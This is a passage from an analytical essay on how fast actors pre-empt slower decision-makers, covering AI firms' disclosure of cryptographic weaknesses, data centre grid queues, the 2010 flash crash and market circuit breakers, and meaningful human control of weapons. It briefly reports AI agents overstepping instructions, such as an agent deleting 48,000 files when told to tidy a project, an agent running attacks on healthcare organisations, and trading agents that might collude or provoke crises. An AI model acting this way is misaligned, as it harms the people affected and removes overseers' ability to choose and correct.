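|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 25 | Always |
| A rival pre-empts with probability *p* | 10 | 25(1 − *p*) | *p* is below 0.6 |
| The investigation is right with probability *q*, and the actor follows it | 10 | 50*q* − 25 | *q* is above 0.7 |
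| The actor can escape a bad result by paying *r* (at most 40) | 30 − *r*/2 | 25 | *r* is above 10 |
| The actor bears only a share *s* of the loss | 30 − 20*s* | 25 | *s* is above 0.25 |

The row on investigations quantifies the Collingridge dilemma. For the car designers of 1908, *q* was close to 0.5, so waiting would have been a waste. The row on escape shows why the cost of reversal also matters. If a company can cheaply withdraw a product that turns out to be bad, it may as well release the product to find out whether it is.

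The last row is the most worrying for AI. A company that expects to bear less than a quarter of the harm, with the rest falling on other people, does better by acting at once, even if it has no rivals. Competition is therefore only sometimes the reason for a company's haste, though companies often cite it.

If a rival has the same prospects, the public gets a gamble worth 10 instead of a considered decision worth 25, whichever actor wins. Each actor's haste also raises *p* for the other, which is how races between AI developers start (see *What would it take to slow consequential decisions on purpose?*).

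### Three conditions for a transfer of choice

Put together, these models suggest that an act by a fast actor takes a choice from the people entitled to make it when all of the following hold:

1. Reversal would cost the entitled body more than it is able or willing to pay.
2. No rule already in force prohibits the act.
3. No slower body controls something that the actor needs and cannot get elsewhere.

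Like the original argument, these conditions also assume that more than one outcome was possible. The conditions on reversal and on rules correspond to premises in that argument, but the condition on needed inputs does not. Leaving it out makes the argument look stronger than it is. Moderna, for example, designed its vaccine in two days but still had to wait for the regulator.

The words "cannot get elsewhere" are there because of cases like the Peace Corps, one of the unilateral acts associated with Howell's book. Congress controls federal spending, so in principle President Kennedy needed its approval to send American volunteers abroad. He set up the agency by executive order in March 1961 and paid for it with existing foreign aid money. The first volunteers reached Ghana in August, so when Congress voted to authorise the agency in September, rejecting it would have meant bringing them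 home.

A prohibition removes some options but does not choose among the rest. If a law in the earlier example prohibits everything above 0.65, the fast actor can still choose anything from 0.30 to 0.65 on its own. In the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed not to test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space or under water. They remained free to test underground, and the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. The treaty sharply reduced radioactive fallout, but each government still decided how many weapons to test and why.

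Even a ban that everyone supports therefore leaves room for choices to be transferred. To prevent this, a rule has to specify what people should do within the range the ban permits, or at least who decides.

Gaps in the rules can also help those who act quickly. In a companion article, *Unilateral Action and Presidential Power*, Moe and Howell argue that presidents' unilateral powers matter because the Constitution does not specify them. Presidents can exploit this ambiguity, and neither Congress nor the courts are likely to stop them. Developers of advanced AI are in a similar position wherever the law does not address what their models can do.

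### Who receives the choice

In the classic division of powers, legislatures make general rules for the future and may take as long as they need, courts judge what has already happened, and the executive deals with the present. In *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time* (2004), the political theorist William Scheuerman argues that as technology and social life speed up, more and more problems look like matters for the executive. Legislatures hand it broad powers because they cannot keep their own laws up to date. He regards this as a danger to liberal democracy.

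In *Blank Checks*, Ferejohn (2012) discusses several legal scholars who see a president's power to make policy without Congress as an advantage in foreign affairs. He notes that two of them, Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, combine a claim about what presidents should be free to do with a claim about what anyone can prevent. The second claim supports the first, because there is little point in insisting that someone restrain the executive if nobody can.

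Scheuerman's account fits the US order that took two of Anthropic's models offline within days, but it fits the events before the order less well. Scheuerman treats speed as an advantage of the president's office, because one person can decide faster than 535 legislators. With AI, whoever runs the models can also act quickly. The firm often moves first and knows most, and the executive branch then acts on what the firm has told it.

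*Operators*, the people who put a system to use, can also make the choice. In the attacks on Argentine healthcare organisations, the operator decided the purpose and presumably chose the victims, but the agent determined how the attacks were carried out, switching tactics too fast for a person to have chosen each one.

We can tell whether a person made a choice by checking whether their instruction fixed the result, without settling the hard philosophical question of whether software can "decide" in the full sense. If a developer tells an agent to delete a folder and it does so, the developer made the choice. If the developer tells it to tidy up a project and it deletes 48,000 files, the instruction allowed many outcomes. The developer lost the chance to choose among them, and no other person made the choice instead.

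Who ends up making the choice affects how they can be held accountable. Voters can remove a president but not a company's board, though a legislature can question the board's members and a court can order them to pay. An AI system has no office to lose and no money of its own, so accountability has to fall on the people who built or deployed it, and each of them can say they did not choose what happened.

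### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

The joint disclosure by Anthropic and OpenAI involved several choices, and the conditions give different results for each.

The fast actors did not choose what should replace the weak cryptography, because a slow public body had already done so. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited proposals for post-quantum standards in 2016, let cryptographers around the world attack the candidates, and published the first standards in August 2024. Part of the timetable was already set too. Otto reports that new purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027, under a rule that predates the NSA's warning.

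The companies chose to warn the US government first. The NSA then briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, whose chief technical officer confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, quotes Matthew Prince, chief executive of Cloudflare, which handles a large share of web traffic: "Yes, we were briefed on something." He advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the methods behind most secure web traffic and online banking, could be at risk.

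Everyone else had only hints. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the NSA's announcement on 2 December that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems in use. The NSA called the threat "significant". In a statement with two other US bodies, it said the advances were not an "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, eight technology companies signed Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), which urged a faster switch but did not mention any discovery.

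Anthropic added to the confusion by publishing separate research that weakens the mathematics behind two of the *new* standards, though without breaking them in practice. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that on 3 December experts were telling businesses they had no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. The experts may still be right, since a weakness is not necessarily a break, but they were advising businesses about a finding they had not seen. The companies confirmed their part two days later.

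Reversal cost seems at first to favour the companies, because a company can publish a withheld attack next week but nobody can take back a published one. By Arrow and Fisher's reasoning, secrecy was the cautious option because it kept publication possible. But as in the Mythos case, nobody can give back the warning time lost to secrecy. Secrecy also left the decision to publish more with the companies and the US government, and a hospital in Brazil had no say in it.

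Most countries ban breaking into other people's computers, so the companies could not lawfully have used the weaknesses against anyone. Those laws do not specify whom a discoverer must tell. Since September 2026 the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report flaws in their products that attackers are actively exploiting, but it does not seem to cover a weakness in public mathematics that nobody is known to have exploited. The companies also needed nothing from a slower body, because they owned the models and the computers and could run tests, tell others or stay silent without a licence.

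All three conditions therefore hold for the warning, and the choice went first to two firms and then to the US executive. The NSA is an awkward recipient because it both protects American systems and intercepts foreign communications, and a secret weakness is useful for interception.

It is hard to say who lost the choice, because no world body has the right to decide how humanity hears about flaws in its cryptography, and a decision can't be taken from someone who was never entitled to make it. But each country's authorities are entitled to decide how to protect their own systems, and those that heard late had less time to do so.

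The companies' main defence is pre-emption. "American labs are not the only research labs," Anthropic and OpenAI wrote, and they cited Goldwasser (2026), *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, to support the claim that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. In the terms of the example, *p* is high. That is a good reason to look for weaknesses quickly, and the two companies' separate discoveries support it. It has much less bearing on whom to tell afterwards. Briefing twenty governments instead of two would not have made a Chinese laboratory any faster, though it would have increased the risk of a leak.

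An earlier case went differently because reversing course was easy. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a candidate for a future signature standard, and an advance against a shortened version of a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use, so Anthropic could publish without endangering anyone. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). Nobody had built anything on HAWK, so the people responsible for it could still decide for themselves what to do with it.

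### Data centres waiting for electricity

AI companies can order chips and approve a new site within months, but a data centre also needs a connection to the electricity grid, which the companies do not control.

Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, reports that the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, expects data centres to use about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, according to its November 2026 outlook. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, counts 93 large planned AI sites with a combined capacity of around 50 gigawatts, roughly Britain's peak demand. In some of the main growth markets, the planned data centres would need more power than the whole market now uses at its peak if companies built them all, according to *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site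 东方财富网.

The planned data centres will not all be built soon. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* reports that projects totalling more than 2,500 gigawatts are stalled in connection queues worldwide. Much of that is wind, solar and battery storage, so the figure does not measure the data centre backlog, but data centres are stuck in the same queues. Electrek reports that applicants in some markets wait years just for a decision.

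Data centres meet two of the conditions for a transfer of choice. A finished one is hard to undo, because the money is spent and the town has come to depend on the taxes, and few places prohibit them outright. But they fail the condition on needed inputs, because a grid operator can refuse a connection however fast the developer moves on everything else. The local public and its regulators therefore still have time to decide whether they want the site and who should pay for the new power lines.

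People may not use the time they have to deliberate. A grid operator usually checks whether the wires can carry the load, not whether the public would rather use the electricity for something else. If the operator serves applicants in order of arrival, acting first decides who in the queue gets the capacity. In 2022 the Greater London Authority warned that some housing schemes in west London might have to wait until 2035 for a connection, largely because data centres had already reserved the capacity. The data centres had it because they applied earlier, not because anyone had weighed them against homes.

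In 2025 Britain's energy regulator approved a new order for the queue, which gives priority to projects that are ready to build. To get priority, power stations and batteries must also fit the national energy plan. If data centres had to pass a test of need, somebody would likewise have to decide each one's place in the queue and justify it.

Developers can also look for power elsewhere. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that consumption by AI-focused data centres rose 50% in 2025, so the queues for grid connections did not stop their growth. Some companies generate their own electricity. Elon Musk's xAI relied on an exemption for temporary equipment to run gas turbines at its Memphis data centre for about a year before the county health department granted a permit for 15 of them in July 2025. A developer that cannot get a connection in Dublin may find one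 in Texas, in which case Dublin's regulator has decided only what happens in Dublin.

Equipment is scarce as well. Modern Power Systems lists gas turbines, transformers and advanced chips among the shortages that slow AI's expansion. These delays also give the public time to deliberate, but no public body controls them, and a rich company can often pay to get its equipment first.

The queues may also get shorter. The IEA estimates that better use of existing lines and more flexible connection rules could connect up to 1,600 of the 2,500 gigawatts in the near term. This is worth doing because the same queues are holding up clean power. But if regulators speed up connections for everyone, towns will lose much of the time they would have had to refuse a data centre or bargain over its terms. Regulators could instead connect the wind farms first and require a public decision on the largest new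 loads.

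## What happened in financial markets, where machines already outpace people?

Queues for grid connections slow AI companies down, although nobody designed them to, whereas stock exchanges competed to process orders faster. In the 1990s, people on trading floors still handled most trades, but by 2010 programs placed most of the orders in American shares. No other field has a longer record of machines outpacing their supervisors, or of attempts to slow the machines down.

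### The crash of 6 May 2010

Two US regulators jointly investigated the best-known failure. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees futures. Their final report, published in September 2010, traces the start of the failure to the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 share index.

At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. Its staff set a program to keep its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The program finished in about twenty minutes. An earlier sale of the same size had taken the company more than five hours, using manual trading and several programs that took account of price.

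High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold much for long, were among the first buyers. They soon held as much as they were willing to and began selling too. With few other buyers left, they passed contracts back and forth among themselves. In fourteen seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The fund company's program used trading volume to gauge how much the market could absorb, so it sold faster. The E-mini fell more than 5% in four and a half minutes.

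The fall then became too fast for anyone to follow. Duffy (2010), testifying to the Senate for CME, the exchange where the E-mini trades, described a drop of 12.75 points in about half a second, which set off an automatic pause. According to CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), CME's system stops trading if the latest trade would set off a chain of *stop-loss orders* and push the price more than six points further. These orders are standing instructions, left by many investors, to sell if the price falls to a certain level. The pause began at 2:45:28 and lasted five seconds. When trading resumed, the E-mini began to recover.

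Shares kept falling for more than a minute. In her testimony as chair of the SEC, *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge*, Schapiro (2010) reports that the Dow Jones index reached its low at 2:47, 9.16% below the previous day's close. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to pause after a sudden move so that staff could check whether the prices were real. Each firm had good reason to pause, but together the pauses left some shares with almost no buyers. The only remaining bids were *stub quotes*, absurd prices that firms post to meet a formal duty to quote, without expecting to trade. One share that had opened above $40 sold for a penny. Then buyers returned, and the Dow regained 543 points in about a minute and a half.

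| Time (p.m.) | What happened | Who made the decision, and when |
|---|---|---|
| 2:32 | The large E-mini sale began | The fund company's staff, beforehand |
| 2:41 to 2:45 | High-frequency traders sold, largely to one another | Their programs, within limits the firms had set earlier |
| 2:45:28 | E-mini trading stopped for five seconds | CME, when it adopted the rule |
| From about 2:45 | Firms stopped bidding for individual shares | Programs at first, then staff at each firm within minutes |
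| After the close | Exchanges cancelled trades | Exchange officials, that evening |

No regulator intervened while prices were falling. People had already made most of the decisions that mattered, some better than others. CME had considered what a chain of stop-loss orders would do, but the fund company's instruction omitted price, the kind of badly worded purpose Wiener had warned about in 1960.

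How much blame the company deserves is still in dispute. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* reports that Waddell & Reed, the firm identified as the seller, replied that its trades were about 1% of the day's volume. Because the crash lasted only minutes, the better measure is the firm's share during its sale, which was about 9%. The high-frequency traders have a better defence. *The Flash Crash*, a study of records that identify every trader in the E-mini, finds that they traded on 6 May much as they had on the three days before, and concludes that they did not cause the crash. That fits the regulators' account, in which ordinary behaviour became harmful when too many firms had the same limits.

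In 2015, US prosecutors also charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from home in London, with placing large E-mini orders that he meant to cancel. He later pleaded guilty, though economists disagree about how much he contributed to the 2010 flash crash. The regulators' report had not mentioned him, so the public learned of this possible cause five years after the twenty-minute crash.

### Cancelling the trades

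After the close, officials from the exchanges agreed to cancel every trade made between 2:40 and 3:00 at a price at least 60% away from the last price before 2:40. According to Schapiro, this affected 326 securities.

Few other fields could have done this. The exchanges had a record of every trade, and everyone who used them had already accepted rules for cancelling "clearly erroneous" trades. American share trades then took three business days to settle, so the money and shares had not yet changed hands. If any one of these had been missing, the sellers would have had to sue thousands of strangers.

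Undoing trades still left some traders with losses. Someone who had sold at 59% below the earlier price got nothing back. A trader who had bought at a penny and resold at $40 could have the purchase canceled but not the sale, and then owe shares they no longer had. The regulators found that fear of this helped keep some firms from buying during the crash. The power to undo trades therefore made the fall a little worse, because nobody knew beforehand how the exchanges would use it.

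The SEC soon approved thresholds, set in advance, for how far a price had to move before exchanges would cancel trades. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of orders in 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders. Before the market opened, the system had sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. Prices had moved far enough for the exchanges to cancel trades in only six stocks, and Knight lost more than $460 million. The exchanges could have rescued the firm by cancelling more trades, but other traders had relied on those prices. Knight's shareholders bore the loss, as shareholders should when their firm makes this kind of mistake.

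### Why firms keep racing

Most of the time markets don't crash, but firms still spend heavily to trade faster. The company Spread Networks reportedly spent $300 million on a cable between Chicago and New Jersey, finished in 2010. It cut a signal's round trip from about 16 thousandths of a second to 13, but microwave towers were soon faster.

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) blames this on the design of exchanges, which process orders one at a time, in order of arrival. Suppose a firm offers to sell a fund that tracks the S&P 500, and the E-mini suddenly rises. The offer is now too cheap, so the firm tries to cancel it while others try to buy. If *N* firms are equally fast, including the one that made the offer, that firm has only a 1/*N* chance of cancelling in time. With six firms, it is too late five times out of six, even though all of them saw the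 news at the same moment.

An example shows why firms keep paying for more speed. Two equally fast firms share a prize of 100, so each gets 50. A faster cable costs 30. If only one firm buys it, that firm wins the whole prize and keeps 70 after paying for the cable, while the other gets nothing. If both buy it, they split the prize and keep 20 each. Buying is better for each firm whatever the other does, but when both buy, they spend 60 in total and neither is faster than the other.

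The evidence from real markets is similar. The typical price gap between the E-mini and the fund lasted 97 thousandths of a second in 2005 and 7 in 2011, according to a summary by the Richmond Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank. Competition made the firms faster, but each gap stayed about as profitable.

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, were the first to measure the races across a whole market. Ordinary market data omit the losers, because an order that arrives too late leaves no trace in them. The researchers obtained every message sent to and from the London Stock Exchange about its 350 largest companies over nine weeks in 2015, including the failed attempts. For the 100 largest companies, they found:

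- about 537 races per share per day, or roughly one a minute;
- a most common winning margin of 5 to 10 millionths of a second;
- about 22% of all trading volume inside races;
- an average prize of about £2.

Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races cost about 0.005% of the value traded, or £5 on a trade of £100,000, but that similar races are worth around $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. Firms that offer to trade recover what they lose by quoting worse prices to everyone. Six firms won 82% of the races. In about 4% of races, the winner's message had arrived after the loser's because of small irregularities in the exchange's computers.

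The researchers acknowledge that these costs are modest compared with what investors gained when trading became electronic. The races also cause almost no further loss of human control, because a person already cannot intervene in a thousandth of a second, let alone a millionth. This matters for the remedies, because some ways of slowing trade help people to decide, while others only change which machine wins.

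### Circuit breakers

A market-wide circuit breaker can give people time to deliberate by halting trading. American exchanges adopted one after the crash of October 1987. It did not halt trading on 6 May 2010 because the market fell by less than 10%, the first threshold. After 2:30 p.m., even a 10% fall would not have triggered it.

Regulators then added a five-minute pause for any S&P 500 share that moved more than 10% in five minutes, and later replaced it with moving price limits. They also lowered the thresholds for halting the whole market. A fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 now stops trading for 15 minutes, except late in the day, and a fall of 20% closes the market until the next morning.

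In March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, trading was halted on four days after hitting the 7% threshold. Hui Chen, an economist quoted by MIT Sloan, asked whether it was necessary to pause so often during "a major fundamental shock". A halt is most useful when prices are wrong and people need time to notice. In 2020 investors had good reason to sell, and a fifteen-minute halt was too short for them to learn how the pandemic would go.

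Halts can also cause the prices of related securities to diverge. On 24 August 2015, the limits on individual securities caused 1,278 halts in 471 shares and funds. Many of the funds stopped trading while the shares they owned did not, so traders had trouble working out what the funds were worth.

China had the worst experience with trading halts. From 4 January 2016, a 5% move in an index of 300 large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. Both happened on the first day and again on 7 January, when the move reached 7% after only one more minute of trading following the first halt, according to the German broadcaster DW. The World Economic Forum's *What just happened to China's stock markets?* (2016) reports 14 minutes of actual trading that day. The regulator suspended the mechanism that evening. Its spokesman, quoted in Fortune's *China suspends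 market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016), said that the mechanism's "negative effect" had outweighed the positive one, but denied that it was the main cause of the slump.

Investors complained that the two thresholds were too low and too close together. The usual explanation is a *magnet effect*. People who expect a halt sell early because they won't be able to sell during it, and their sales trigger it. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues model this in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024). Their model predicts that prices become much more volatile as the market nears a threshold, which makes a halt more likely, and their data support the prediction.

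Studies of the Chinese halts disagree. *Unintended consequences of market wide circuit breakers in China*, by Kim, Suardi and Zhao, concludes that the halts made the market slower to find the right price and added to volatility. *Do Circuit Breakers Impede Trading Behavior?* finds no magnet effect between the two thresholds. Two days of halts are too little evidence to settle the question. Investors also had other reasons to sell that week: the central bank had let the currency weaken, and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire. The index rose on 8 January, the first day without the breaker, but finished the month about 21% down. That suggests the regulator's spokesman was right about the main cause, even if the breaker made those two days worse.

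The regulator at least corrected its mistake quickly, dropping the rule after four trading days. It could do this because nobody had yet built anything that depended on the rule, and Collingridge recommended keeping decisions easy to reverse. By contrast, nobody noticed the weakness of the American rule in force in 2010 until a crash exposed it.

### A delay of 350 microseconds

IEX, an American exchange, always slows trading slightly. Incoming orders pass through about 38 miles of coiled optical fibre, which, with the rest of the route, delays them by 350 microseconds (millionths of a second).

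IEX's delay works because the exchange does not apply it to itself. Delaying everyone equally would not change who trades first. Suppose an investor leaves an order at IEX to buy at the midpoint between the best prices elsewhere. When prices fall on another exchange, a fast trader will try to sell to that investor at the old midpoint. The coil delays the trader's order, but IEX receives the new prices without the delay and adjusts the investor's order first.

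The SEC approved IEX as an exchange in June 2016, after deciding that IEX's delay was too short to interfere with fair access to its prices. Rivals had predicted that the delay would harm the wider market, but Edwin Hu, an economist at the SEC, studied the change and found no such harm. Few other exchanges copied the delay for long. The New York Stock Exchange added the same delay to one of its smaller markets in 2017 and dropped it about two years later.

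Delaying orders, a practice known as a "speed bump", can protect slow investors or give fast ones another advantage, depending largely on who is exempt. In 2015 the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha began to delay some orders by one to three thousandths of a second, but exempted certain orders from firms that offered to trade. Haoming Chen, Sean Foley, Michael Goldstein and Thomas Ruf found that the change benefited the fast firms that could use the exemption and made trading worse across the Canadian market.

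### Auctions at fixed intervals

Budish and colleagues propose removing the reward for speed. An exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second, treat them as simultaneous, and trade them at the single price that best matches supply and demand. It would then repeat the process. Exchanges already use this kind of auction to open and close the trading day.

This weakens the race in two ways. A fast trader gains only from news that arrives so late in the interval that slower traders miss the deadline. If the fast trader is ahead by *δ* and the interval lasts *τ*, that happens in a fraction

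*δ* / *τ*

of cases. With a lead of 100 microseconds and an interval of a tenth of a second, this is one case in a thousand. Traders who do arrive in time also have to compete on price. If a share offered at £10.00 is suddenly worth £10.05, the first buyer under the present system gains 5 pence. In an auction, several buyers would bid the price up towards £10.05, and most of the gain would go to the seller.

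Aquilina and colleagues estimate from the London data, not from a trial, that ending these races would cut investors' trading costs by 17%. In a letter to the CFTC, Budish, Cramton and Shim also suggest that auctions would make small flash crashes less likely, since more orders would be available to trade at any one time. This is plausible but has less evidence. There is little experience of whole markets using auctions, and if anything it counts against them. Taiwan's stock exchange traded through auctions every few seconds until March 2020, when it switched to continuous trading.

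Exchanges have little reason to try auctions on their own. They earn money by selling fast data and space for traders' computers beside their own, and auctions would make both less valuable. An exchange that adopted auctions alone might also lose business to its rivals. This is a good argument for a regulator to run a trial on a limited number of shares, with the same rules on every exchange.

No supervisor could deliberate in a tenth of a second, let alone in 350 microseconds. Both remedies make trading cheaper or fairer, but neither would have given the fund company's staff time to notice what their program was doing in 2010.

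### What regulators expect from AI agents

Trading programs in 2010 followed fairly simple instructions. Regulators now worry about agents that choose their own strategies and about many firms relying on the same few models.

In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the British financial system, warned that trading models might learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely. In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators internationally, said authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring how financial firms use AI.

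The warnings became more specific in 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*, reports that Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said agents could make markets more volatile if they reacted in unison, and that new regulation might be necessary. Philippine Times' *AI agents could trigger market meltdown*, reprinted from the Russian state broadcaster RT, adds that the Bank thought relying on human oversight might no longer be realistic. Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, reports that in November Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's committee, said agents could also collude and threaten the supply of firms willing to trade.

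Some theory supports the fear of collusion. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes research by Winston Wei Dou and Itay Goldstein in which AI speculators could coordinate to exploit investors who buy when prices rise and sell when they fall. This would be hard to police because laws against collusion usually require an agreement between people, and the firms that own the AI speculators may never have made one.

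Some official warnings about AI and markets concern risks other than speed. Randall (2026), in *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets*, reports that the FSB and two North American regulators cited high share prices, borrowing by small investors and weak cybersecurity. Investors can overpay for shares in AI companies even when trading is slow, and pausing trading with a circuit breaker would not make those shares worth more.

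Traders expect the change to take longer. Those St. Clair (2026) interviewed for *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* pointed to the risk of rogue agents and the value of personal relationships. They have jobs to defend, but what happened to Knight also gives firms a reason to be careful. Regulators probably still have time to test trading halts in simulated markets full of AI agents before they have to rely on those halts in a real one.

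### What other fields can copy

CME's pause is the most encouraging part of this record. People with time to think wrote the rule, and a computer later applied it within a fraction of a second, faster than any person could have. The pause seems to have worked, although the evidence is from a single afternoon and much of the case comes from CME. A CME Group chart shows that E-mini prices stopped falling at the pause while share prices, which had no such protection, kept falling. Buyers might have returned five seconds later even without the pause.

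The E-mini traded in only one place, an advantage that most activities lack. American shares trade on 16 exchanges and more than 50 other venues. On 6 May, the New York Stock Exchange switched some shares to slower, manual trading while its competitors continued at full speed. The CFTC and SEC report that some people suspected orders then went elsewhere and prices fell further, while others thought the slower trading helped. The pauses later introduced for individual shares applied on every exchange at once.

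A company that runs an AI model on its own computers is the closest equivalent to a single trading venue, which is why one US order could take two of Anthropic's models offline. Nobody can do the same to a model that thousands of people have downloaded, just as no exchange can halt trading at its rivals.

Markets also produce a number, the price, that everyone can see and a rule can refer to. File deletions are easy to count too, but it is much harder to say what number should stop an agent from giving bad medical advice or a company from training a dangerous model (see *What would it take to slow consequential decisions on purpose?*). A price shows only that something unusual is happening. On 6 May, people had to work out whether the cause was bad data, bad news or a bad program.

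Other fields can undo a machine's actions only where someone has prepared for it. The trades of 2010 could be cancelled because they settled slowly, and a company can similarly restore deleted files if it has kept backups. There is no comparable way to undo a missile strike or the copying of a medical record.

Pausing a market also does unusually little harm, because everyone still owns what they owned before the pause. But a pause during a cyberattack leaves the intruder inside the network, and the defenders may need that time more than the attacker does.

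## What does "meaningful human control" of weapons require, and does it leave time to decide?

Soldiers, like people defending a computer network, may help the enemy by taking time to think. Even so, weapons policy has produced the most developed standard for keeping decisions with people, called meaningful human control. The campaigners and scholars who worked it out wrote a good deal about the information and authority people need, but at first very little about the time they need.

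### From a campaign demand to a definition

Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns to limit weapons, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into use in 2013. The British government had promised that its weapons would always be under human control, and Article 36 asked what that meant. In a briefing paper that November, it called for human control over each individual attack. The people responsible would have to know enough about the target area, the weapon's likely effects and why the target had been suggested. A person would have to act to start the attack, and those who assessed the information and carried it out would have to answer for the result.

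The word "meaningful" was meant to exclude control that is only formal. According to *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026), the organisation holds that it matters less who presses the button than whether that person can interpret the information that leads to pressing it.

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre defined the idea more precisely in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), a paper for a Washington think tank. Under their definition, operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon, and know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to be sure the attack is lawful. The weapon must also be designed and tested, and its operators trained, so that they can control it effectively.

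Horowitz and Scharre checked the idea of meaningful human control against weapons that armies already used. A soldier who fires a homing missile often cannot call it back, so a rule requiring control until impact would have outlawed weapons that hardly anyone objected to. Their definition therefore gives part of the control to engineers and trainers, who do their work months or years before an attack. If they do that work well, the operator's last few seconds matter less.

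### Control while the captain sleeps

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven went further in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They started from a theory of moral responsibility, on which people control what they do if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. They turned this into two conditions for a machine:

- **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. If those reasons or facts were different, it would act differently.
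- **Tracing.** At least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for it.

Neither condition requires anyone to decide at the moment the system acts. Suppose a warship's captain expects missile attacks. In the afternoon, the captain sets the ship's guns to fire automatically at anything approaching low over the water at more than 250 metres a second. The captain has studied the test results, knows that no airliner flies like that, and accepts responsibility for the order. At three the next morning, the guns destroy a missile while the captain is asleep.

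Tracking holds because the guns fired at the kind of object the captain had reason to destroy, and would not have fired at an airliner. Tracing holds because the captain understood the system and answers for it. The captain made the decision twelve hours earlier, by authorising the guns to fire.

Suppose the two governments agree a ceasefire at midnight, and an enemy pilot then flies home low and fast past the ship. The captain no longer has a reason to fire, but the guns will fire anyway. Tracking fails at midnight and does not hold again until somebody wakes the captain or switches off the guns. Time still matters on this account, though nobody has to decide within the seconds of the attack. Somebody has to notice when the reasons change and reach the controls before the system next acts.

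The longer a system runs on one instruction, the more likely such a change becomes. According to Amoroso and colleagues, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, concluded in 2021 that people can properly supervise an autonomous weapon only if limits are set on how long, how widely and on what scale it operates.

### The American standard of "appropriate" judgment

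The United States avoids the word "control". The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 paper for UN talks, the US government said that the appropriate level varies with the weapon, the kind of warfare and even between functions of the same weapon. It added that judgment means broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control.

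This wording has some merit. A submarine commander who has fired a homing torpedo no longer controls it in any ordinary sense, but may have used very good judgment in firing it. The directive also requires senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or request further instructions. The sleeping captain's guns would easily meet these requirements, at least until midnight.

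The directive sets no minimum for what counts as "appropriate", so an officer cannot learn from it whether twenty seconds is long enough to approve an air strike. The department that sets the pace of operations also decides what is appropriate, and in January 2026 it adopted a strategy of taking up AI at "wartime speed".

### Time as a separate requirement

Information and authority depend on time. A file on a target is of no use to an operator who cannot read it before the strike, and the right to refuse is of no use if refusing takes longer than the decision window. If *W* is the window, a person has a real decision only when

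*W* ≥ time to read + time to check + time to act.

When *W* is too short, the operator still has to look at the screen and press something. Checking is the only step they can skip while appearing to do the job, so they skip it first.

Amoroso and colleagues therefore extend meaningful human control to *decision-support systems*, which recommend targets or warn of attacks but leave the decision to a person. Earlier debate was mostly about weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. With decision support, a person already makes the decision, but Amoroso and colleagues argue that this person must also be able to judge whether the system's findings are true, form a considered view of its advice and estimate what would happen if they followed it.

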